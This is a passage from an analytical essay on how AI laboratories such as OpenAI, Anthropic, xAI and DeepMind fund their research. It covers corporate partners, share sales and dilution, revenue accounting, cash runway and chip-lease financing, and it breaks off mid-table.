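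Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, eighteen months after Karpathy's letter. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. But O'Brien reports that Microsoft wanted a way to compete with Google in AI research, and OpenAI wanted data centres it could not afford. The deal did not require the two companies to have similar cultures. Microsoft's commitments to OpenAI later grew to $13 billion.

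Microsoft gained a lot of influence over OpenAI without owning it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, and Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within five days. The board had the legal power to remove its chief executive, but it could not keep him out while Microsoft had enough computers and was ready to hire the whole workforce.

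Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, according to OpenAI. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud supplier and keeps a 27 per cent stake. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 or until the payments reach an undisclosed total. These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. A source cited by Quartz (2026) put the rate at 20 per cent, so OpenAI would pay $2 billion on $10 billion of sales.

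Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. These sums include cloud bills and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Microsoft does not disclose its profit on them, so they cannot show how well its $13 billion investment has paid off.

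OpenAI plans to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) notes. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the latest quarter. Even if all of that was cloud spending, the planned purchases would take more than six years at the same rate. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traced about 70 per cent of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

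Karpathy was looking for one rich parent company, but OpenAI found several suppliers that competed for its business. Amazon, one of the two companies he had named as a poor match, said in February 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal but took no legal action. OpenAI had also begun renting computing capacity from Google's cloud in summer 2025.

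Partners can also fail by turning a laboratory into a permanent customer. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* finds real merit in OpenAI's case for taking private capital, but raises the question of whether the leading laboratories will ever stop depending on the technology giants for money and computing hardware. Having several suppliers reduces this danger for OpenAI but does not remove it.

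### xAI inside SpaceX

When Musk left OpenAI, he said he would build advanced AI at Tesla. Instead, in 2023 he started xAI as a separate company with its own investors. In February 2025, xAI led a group that made a formal takeover offer for OpenAI, which OpenAI turned down. Taylor told the court that the offer had surprised him, according to DW.

The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that SpaceX was negotiating in January 2026 to buy xAI with its own shares, ahead of a planned public offering. The companies merged the next month on terms that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. The share exchange brought in no cash, but it let Musk pay for xAI's Grok models with income from rockets and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and raise money for both businesses by selling shares in one company.

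This is the nearest anyone has come to carrying out the Tesla plan, with rockets and satellites in place of cars. It has the same weakness, because SpaceX could not support the laboratory from its profits alone. Press reports in January 2026 put SpaceX's 2025 earnings at about $8 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, and xAI's cash burn at $7.8 billion for the first nine months of that year. At that pace xAI would use up about $10.4 billion in a full year, more than SpaceX earned even before paying for new rockets and satellites. The plan therefore relied on outside investors, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026. It also rents some of xAI's computers to Anthropic.

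Musk controls the combined company, as he had wanted to control OpenAI. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also a large shareholder, with $80 billion of SpaceX shares. The stake does not let Alphabet direct xAI's research, but Alphabet would profit if Musk's counterweight to Google succeeded. By late 2026 xAI had not overtaken either of the two laboratories that led the model rankings.

Musk had once planned for Tesla to own his AI laboratory, but Tesla became one of the laboratory's smaller investors. In January 2026, shortly before the merger, it agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI.

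### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind is a longer-running example of a laboratory owned by a rich parent. Google bought it in 2014 and paid for years of research that earned almost nothing from outside customers. DeepMind's British accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, when its parent also wrote off £1.1 billion in loans to DeepMind. Few independent laboratories could have survived such losses. Google's funding gave DeepMind time to produce AlphaFold, which had no obvious route to profit when the work began.

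DeepMind's access to computers depended on its parent's priorities. In his July 2017 memo, Sutskever told Musk that when people at Google Brain trained their neural networks, it apparently "eats up everyone's quotas at DeepMind". This was hearsay about a competitor, but a laboratory inside a company has to share machines with the company's other teams, and it cannot easily switch suppliers the way OpenAI later did.

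DeepMind's founders also tried for years to negotiate a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, whose main task became building Gemini for Google's products. The merger gave him far more people and computing power than DeepMind had ever had, but the laboratory lost much of its freedom to choose its own work.

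OpenAI's founders feared a similar loss of freedom at Tesla. Unlike DeepMind, a Tesla laboratory would have been independent of Google, but its researchers would have needed Musk's agreement to work on anything that did not help sell cars.

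## Private investors, public shareholders and revenue

Karpathy doubted that OpenAI could catch up with Google by becoming a business. He expected a product to take years and distract from research, and he warned that investors might push the lab in the wrong directions. OpenAI became a business anyway, as did Anthropic, which was founded later. In 2026 the two companies raised about $345 billion by selling shares, including some that investors have promised but may not have paid yet. For comparison, Google spent $46.5 billion on capital expenditure and research in 2018.

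### How expected revenue becomes capital

Someone who buys shares in a laboratory is buying part of its future profits, so the laboratory can raise money on revenue it has not yet earned. OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion for 2030 in a July 2026 presentation, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Suppose an investor believes that forecast, expects a quarter of the revenue to be profit, and expects the stock market to value the company at 25 times its yearly profit. OpenAI would then be worth about $2.19 trillion in 2030. To earn a return of 20 per cent a year for four years, the investor could value OpenAI at no more than about $1.05 trillion today ($2.19 trillion ÷ 1.2⁴).

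The profit margin and the multiple are invented, but the example shows why a company with heavy losses can still raise large sums. That can change quickly. If the investor cuts the 2030 revenue forecast by a third, the price falls by a third, even if this year's sales are on plan.

New shares leave the existing owners with a smaller part of the company, which investors call dilution:

share of the company sold = money raised ÷ (value before the sale + money raised)

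In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors who valued it at $730 billion before the new money, so they received 14.3 per cent of the company. The OpenAI Foundation had owned about 26 per cent. If it bought no new shares and nothing else changed, the sale reduced its stake to about 22 per cent. But the company's valuation had risen from $500 billion the previous October to $852 billion including the new money, so the smaller stake was worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion.

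### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The companies announced the 2025 rounds and Anthropic's February 2026 round themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gives the terms of Anthropic's May round. The valuations include the money raised in each round.

| Date | Company | Money raised | Valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
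| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (flotation and private sale) | $117 billion after costs | $1.5 trillion | about 8% |

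The table leaves out the investment of up to $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic in November 2025. It also leaves out a $6.6 billion sale of OpenAI shares in October 2025, because that money went to current and former staff.

Someone who owned 10 per cent of Anthropic just before the March 2025 round would have held about 6.9 per cent after the flotation, ignoring shares issued to staff and lenders. The value of that stake would have risen from $5.8 billion to about $104 billion. Dilution costs owners little while the valuation rises this fast, but much more if it falls and the company still needs money. A company that has to raise $45 billion a year sells 3.5 per cent of itself each year at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but 10 per cent at $400 billion.

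OpenAI is struggling to fill its current funding round. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Too few investors were interested, so it lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion and had given investors more time. The new terms would sell only about 1.6 per cent of the company, so dilution is not the obstacle. Investors may think the price is too high. If so, OpenAI could probably still raise the money at a lower valuation, but that would reduce the value of the shares it uses to attract researchers.

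OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing from the autumn to 2027, after filing confidential paperwork in June. Its official reason was growing public concern about the risks of AI, but some investors also doubted that the market would value a company with such losses reasonably, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Two OpenAI investors told the Financial Times that the company might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

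Anthropic listed first and raised more than it had planned. It offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in all, in the prospectus it filed two days before trading began (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) also counts a $26 billion private sale to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, and extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, for a total of nearly $120 billion. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this money, so Anthropic received that part earlier but gained no new support from it.

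Reports of Anthropic's value since then conflict. Dina put its market value at $1.4 trillion on 2 December, slightly below the flotation price. Two days later, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put the shares 45 per cent above that price, which would imply a value of about $2.2 trillion. Anthropic keeps the money it raised whichever figure is correct.

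### What the two companies earn and lose

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Most of that growth came in 2026, when revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of its short-term compute costs and the donation charge.

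OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and presentations to investors. Its audited accounts, which Zitron (2026) saw for *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by about half from the previous quarter to $10 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter, up from $10.1 billion. Dina's figure of $13.5 billion includes employees' stock pay, as does Anthropic's $567 million.

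| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, including stock pay | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |

Both companies have also reported much larger net losses because of charges that used no cash, so these losses don't show how long either company can keep spending. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. It had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and as the shares rose in value, accounting rules required it to record a larger debt. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's cash flow for the same six months was positive $3.9 billion. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 included a similar charge of $41.6 billion.

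OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how their customers' spending can grow. On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year. But a subscriber who starts using ChatGPT twice as much pays nothing extra and costs OpenAI more to serve. Companies that pay by usage can increase their spending many times over. By September about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in twelve months, according to Rijo. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

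OpenAI has moved in the same direction, and Brockman said in November that businesses now bring in most of its revenue. But its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its own target. The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2, which early testers disliked. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to 虎嗅网.

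Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting halt, since OpenAI had grown by half in the previous quarter. Anthropic also grew unevenly in 2026, by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

### Why the revenue figures are not counted alike

Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers, but they record these sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. A company that counted only its own share would record $80 of revenue and none of that cost. Profit is the same either way, but revenue is 25% higher under the first method.

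Whether a company records the full sale or only its share depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and has to deliver the product, the accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic considers itself the seller, while OpenAI treats the cloud company as the seller in some deals. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Under its terms with Microsoft, OpenAI recorded only its 20 per cent cut of sales through Microsoft's cloud early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, so a $100 sale added only $20 to its revenue.

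This explains why OpenAI's annualised revenue seemed to fall from $70 billion to $50 billion in the autumn. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) found that the higher figure had been an attempt to count sales by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the companies. If the whole difference came from sales on which OpenAI kept 20 per cent, customers were spending $25 billion a year on them, of which OpenAI was recording $5 billion.

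How far ahead Anthropic appears to be depends on how revenue is counted. At the end of September, Anthropic had $71 billion of annualised revenue by its own method, almost the same as OpenAI's $70 billion. Axios' source estimated that counting only Anthropic's share would reduce its revenue by 6 to 10 per cent, to between $64 billion and $67 billion, compared with $50 billion at OpenAI. Customers were therefore spending about the same on each company's AI, but Anthropic kept more of the money, and the amount a laboratory keeps is the better measure of how long it can last.

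Annualising adds another uncertainty, because a short period can be unusual. Both companies multiplied four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic multiplied its monthly subscriptions by 12, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in December that advertising had reached an annualised $3 billion, but that figure was scaled up from a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping.

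### How long the money lasts

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so to reach the full-year figure it must burn an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters, an annual rate of $55 billion. That rate will then have to fall for OpenAI to meet its 2027 forecast.

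A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion "on its balance sheet", which may include more than cash. That amount would last 2.9 years at $45 billion a year, or 2.4 years at $55 billion.

A rough reconstruction gives a lower figure for OpenAI's cash at the end of 2026. The company began the year with about $25 billion and has since raised $122 billion and $11 billion, which leaves $113 billion after subtracting the year's burn. But Amazon attached conditions to $35 billion of its investment in the March round. Without that money, OpenAI would end the year with about $78 billion, not counting anything it has borrowed.

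OpenAI's cash burn is likely to rise again after 2027. In its July presentation, the company forecast that it would burn a total of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from $305 billion in a forecast two months earlier. If that total still holds, OpenAI will burn about $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, an average of $64 billion a year.

| | If all $130 billion is spendable | If Amazon's $35 billion has not arrived |
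|---|---|---|
| Money at the end of 2026 | $126 billion | $78 billion |
| Money at the end of 2027 | $86 billion | $38 billion |
| Money runs out | spring 2029 | summer 2028 |

OpenAI could do without outside money once its revenue covered its spending. Revenue plus cash burn roughly equals its cash spending, which comes to $80 billion in 2026 ($35 billion + $45 billion) and $145 billion in 2027 ($105 billion + $40 billion). How much revenue must grow for OpenAI to break even in 2028 depends on how that spending changes.

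| OpenAI's spending in 2028 | Revenue needed to break even | Yearly growth needed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the 2026 level | $80 billion | 1.5-fold |
| Same as in 2027 | $145 billion | 2.0-fold |
| Grows as fast as in 2027 | $263 billion | 2.7-fold |

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which would be fast enough for any of these, but it plans to increase spending so much afterwards that it still forecasts burning cash for years. The revenue forecast is also demanding. If annualised revenue starts the year at $50 billion and grows at a steady rate, it has to rise by almost 12 per cent a month, to about $190 billion by December, to meet the forecast.

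Anthropic took in more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, so dividing its cash by its burn rate cannot show how long its money will last. The computing power it has already ordered could still exhaust that money, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Its other costs, excluding stock pay and the donation charge, come to about $18 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic would need about $89 billion of revenue over those twelve months to cover both. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, which is $21 billion too little. To close that gap, revenue would have to average 31 per cent above the third quarter's pace, and by the end of October it was already about 19 per cent above it.

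Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Adding the flotation brings the total to $264 billion, enough to cover an annual shortfall of $21 billion for more than twelve years. But its bills will rise, because it has agreed to spend about $895 billion over as long as two decades. If most of that fell due within five years, the average would be about $165 billion a year. Without growth, the reserve would then last only about two years beyond September 2027.

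By this test Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue almost covers its spending, and it has just shown that it can raise over $100 billion at once. OpenAI's revenue covers about 44 per cent of its spending, and investors have hesitated over a fairly small funding round. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. But it has enough money for at least another 18 months, so it does not have to persuade investors immediately.

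### Yearly spending beside Google's

The table compares each company's compute spending with Google's capex and research spending in 2018, and with the roughly $200 billion of capex Google plans for 2026. Anthropic's 2026 figure assumes that it spends the same in the fourth quarter as in the third.

| | Spending | Compared with Google in 2018 ($46.5 billion) | Compared with Google's 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
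| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 108% | 25% |
| Anthropic's compute, 2026 | $29 billion | 62% | 14% |
| Anthropic's commitments, October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | 152% | 35% |

So OpenAI should reach the 2018 yardstick this year, eight years after Karpathy's letter, and Anthropic should pass it in 2027. Including payroll would add a few billion dollars to each company's figure but wouldn't change those dates. Neither company's spending is close to Google's current budget, though much of Google's capital spending serves its cloud customers.

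OpenAI's longer-term plans are closer to Google's scale. It expects to use about $856 billion of computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. It expects about $840 billion of revenue over the same period, which is less than the cost of computing alone. Stan explains that the forecast cash burn is much smaller than the computing bill because partners finance much of the construction. The plan therefore depends on those partners as well as on shareholders.

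### Three possibilities for January 2028

Karpathy's decade ends on 31 January 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic grow as they expect, both will still be competing with Google then and spending well above Google's 2018 level. OpenAI will have taken in $105 billion in 2027 and have between $38 billion and $86 billion left, before any new share sales. It will still depend on outside money, but investors will have good reason to provide it. Anthropic could pay for its existing orders from revenue and might raise money only to order more.

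If revenue instead stayed flat, OpenAI would take in $50 billion in 2027. If it still spent $145 billion, it would burn $95 billion and run out of money between October 2027 and April 2028. In practice it would cut its plans long before then. If it held spending at $80 billion, it could last between two and a half and four years, but the cuts would probably fall on research compute, because serving customers brings in revenue. Anthropic would have more than $200 billion in January 2028 even if its compute bills doubled in October 2027, so its difficulty would come later. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that the company can easily pay for its commitments if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

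The third possibility is that investors stop buying shares in AI companies. This alone would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic before 2028. If revenue grows as forecast, OpenAI's money would last until at least summer 2028, and Anthropic has already completed its flotation. But investors would most likely stop buying because revenue had disappointed, so OpenAI could easily face both problems together. It would then have to shrink or find a buyer in 2027. Google would also have to build less, but its advertising income would still pay for a large research programme.

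Anthropic therefore lasts to the end of Karpathy's decade in all three cases, but OpenAI can do so without large cuts only if its revenue starts growing again.

### Whether products distracted from research

OpenAI and Anthropic make the two highest-ranked models, so selling products has not prevented them from doing leading research, despite Karpathy's concern that it would be a distraction. Product sales also paid for much of that research. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, far more than any donor was offering in 2018.

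OpenAI's accounts show that research and development fell from 63 per cent of its costs in 2024 to 56 per cent in 2025, while sales and marketing rose from 9 to 17 per cent. This could mean that the company is distracted, or just that it has more to sell. By OpenAI's own count, its researchers have not slowed down, as each active experimenter ran 1.68 times as many experiments in the four weeks to 18 October 2026 as in the previous year's baseline.

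GPT-6.2 was one of the two most capable models in the world when it came out, but it sold poorly. 虎嗅网 reports that it took 5.9 per cent of spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week to 3 December, compared with 23.9 per cent for GPT-6 at the same point after its launch. Altman admitted on launch day that OpenAI had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. Revenue is supposed to fund further research, so these weak sales give OpenAI a strong reason to move staff from making models more capable to making them more pleasant to use.

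Anthropic has had less of this conflict because its best-selling product is useful to its own researchers. Claude Code, its programming tool, earns money from other companies and also writes most of Anthropic's code. Karpathy imagined a product unrelated to research that would compete with it for people's time, a description that fits self-driving cars better than a coding assistant.

### Whether investors pressed in the wrong direction

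OpenAI's 2025 funding round also supports Karpathy's warning about investors. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led the round, could withhold at least $10 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI did so in October. The nonprofit kept control, but investors had used their money to remove the cap that the founders had designed to restrain them.

OpenAI's daily work has also become more commercial. It began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called advertising a "last resort". In December, Brockman told staff in a memo that until the company lists, its main measure of success will be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. A research project that might earn money in five years scores badly on this measure. The memo is days old, so its effect on research is unknown.

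Investors have not got everything they wanted. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September for safety research, while it was trying to raise money, and later acknowledged that the pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic limits its shareholders' power more formally, because it is a public benefit corporation and its founders hold a majority of the general vote.

But investors without votes can still influence a company that will want more of their money. Dario Amodei said he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", a remark that Fortune (2026) recalled when Anthropic filed to go public. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so its tone does not prove that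 Anthropic has changed its research. But Anthropic's shares now trade every day, and if their price fell, the company would have to sell more of them to raise the same amount, and its researchers' pay would become less attractive.

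## Rented computing power and dependence on Google

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, but it had already promised its suppliers $900.9 billion. It cannot pay for that much computing power in advance, so other companies buy the machines and Anthropic pays over many years to use them. Several of those companies also lend it money or own its shares. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, designs many of the chips and sells a competing model.

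### How lenders buy chips for Anthropic

In the simplest arrangement, a cloud company builds a data centre, fills it with chips and charges Anthropic for using them. Anthropic also increasingly leases chips directly, for data centres dedicated to its own work. In April 2026 it announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Google and Broadcom develop the chips together, and Broadcom supplies them to Anthropic.

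The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic could not pay Broadcom for the chips on delivery because it had no credit rating and banks would not lend it enough. Google was already spending record sums, and Broadcom did not want to tie up its own capital. Morgan Stanley therefore helped set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them out. Its first purchase, in June, was about a million TPUs.

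1. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages commit $34.5 billion of loans to the vehicle.
2. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs and remains their owner.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the lenders' interest and gradually repays the loans.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks go into service, according to Epoch AI. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment the lenders could seize.

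Broadcom has promised to cover about $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying rent and the used chips sell for too little. Its promise made the borrowing cheaper. The Paypers reports that investors lent $24 billion of the covered debt at 5.75 per cent, while $4.5 billion of debt without Broadcom's support cost 8.5 per cent. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise explains only part of it, because the lenders without support are also repaid after the others and would charge more in any deal.

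In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a similar vehicle with $63 billion for deliveries from 2027. Broadcom again supports an amount equal to the most senior debt.

### Rent that turns into debt

Anthropic's largest known hardware contract is a five-year TPU lease worth $125.2 billion, according to a Reuters report on KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. If spread evenly, the rent is about $6.3 billion a quarter. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the total rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. That would cover a third of the lease, or about 20 months of rent. Such credit from a seller to its customer is called supplier finance.

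The contract took effect on 31 March 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, sets out its terms. Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. When a quarter's rent falls due, it can give Broadcom a note instead of paying. The note carries interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic does not pay this interest in cash either. Every quarter the interest becomes part of the debt, and Anthropic then owes interest on that as well:

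debt after n quarters = rent paid with notes × (1 + yearly rate ÷ 4)ⁿ

If Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent with notes and repays nothing, the debt grows like this.

| Time since the notes were issued | Debt at 9 per cent | Debt at 13 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

If Anthropic drew the whole $42 billion in equal amounts over the 20 quarters of the lease, it would owe about $52 billion by the time it issued the last note. The holder may be able to convert the notes into Anthropic shares, which would dilute existing shareholders.

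Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its flotation, and their 9 per cent rate gives it good reason to use its new cash first. The notes are more useful as a reserve for bad years, but they may be hardest to use then. Anthropic's prospectus warns that certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payable at once and also limit the company's use of the notes to pay it.

### Who loses if demand falls

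If customers buy less of Claude than Anthropic expects, Anthropic's shareholders lose first, because the company must keep paying for idle machines. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he described planning for growth near the 10th percentile of what the company thinks possible, a level it should exceed nine times out of ten. But Anthropic signed its largest contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom after he said this, so his remark is weak evidence of how cautious those contracts are.

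If Anthropic stopped paying rent altogether, Broadcom and the lenders would lose money. Suppose this happened while the June vehicle still owed its full $34.5 billion, and the used chips sold for $18 billion. The lenders with Broadcom's support would receive that $18 billion, plus $12 billion from Broadcom. The other lenders would lose their $4.5 billion. In practice the debt would probably be smaller, because Anthropic repays some of it each quarter. But the chips might also sell for less, since a slump deep enough to ruin Anthropic would leave few buyers for a million used TPUs.

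Broadcom has therefore taken on much of the risk of its own sale. It could owe lenders up to $30 billion for the June vehicle and more for October's, and it could hold $42 billion of Anthropic's notes. It also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, as Zinner notes, and expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for computing chips in 2027.

### Anthropic's contracts by supplier

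The cloud figures below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The other figures come from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the prospectus as it stood in September.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
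| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | about $161.2 billion | five years for the largest lease | neither side, except after a default |
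| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | to 2029 | mostly on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | undisclosed | undisclosed |

These six come to about $542 billion. The rest of the $900.9 billion covers other contracts and leases, including some for facilities that have not opened yet. About half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the $70.7 billion due by September 2027, payments average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, compared with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October.

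According to the prospectus, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the commitments carry conditions or rights of termination. These terms offer Anthropic little help in the near term because they apply to only about $4.3 billion of the first year's bills. Some also work against Anthropic, because a supplier that cannot raise money, find a site or obtain a permit may never deliver the computing power.

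The SpaceX contract is the easiest to leave. SpaceX's prospectus put the rent at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a 90-day exit for either side, according to InterCapital. At that rent, Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. Its later filing gives the larger figure in the table, so the companies have evidently expanded the deal. The short notice also lets Musk, who owns a competing laboratory, take the computers back within three months.

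### The take-or-pay clause with Google

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud by July 2033, an average of about $16.5 billion a year. According to its prospectus, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Anthropic used only $100 billion of computing power, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion.

The clause also gives Anthropic less reason to move work elsewhere. Without a minimum, Anthropic would save $300 million by moving $1 billion of Google's work to a supplier that charged $700 million. But if Anthropic was already on course to use less than the minimum, it would pay the new supplier $700 million and still owe Google the $1 billion. Switching would cost more than staying, whatever the new supplier charged. The clause has no such effect once Anthropic's use is above the minimum, and so far Anthropic has kept ordering more. The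 minimum rose from $111.1 billion in September to $114.5 billion in late October and $121.3 billion a week later.

In return, Anthropic gets capacity at a predictable price, well below what it pays on short-term contracts. Google gets a customer whose payments it can count on when it builds.

### Commitments compared with revenue

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it was targeting around $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Its July presentation put the figure for 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion, 43 per cent more. Stan points out that the February figure covered only compute, while the July figure covered "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. Both figures are plans and may include spending for which OpenAI has not signed contracts.

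A third figure, $750 billion, is for Anthropic and included deals still under negotiation in October, according to EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed signed commitments of $895.4 billion, which rose to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

The table divides each total by the latest annualised revenue, $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI.

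| Total | What it covers | Multiple of annualised revenue |
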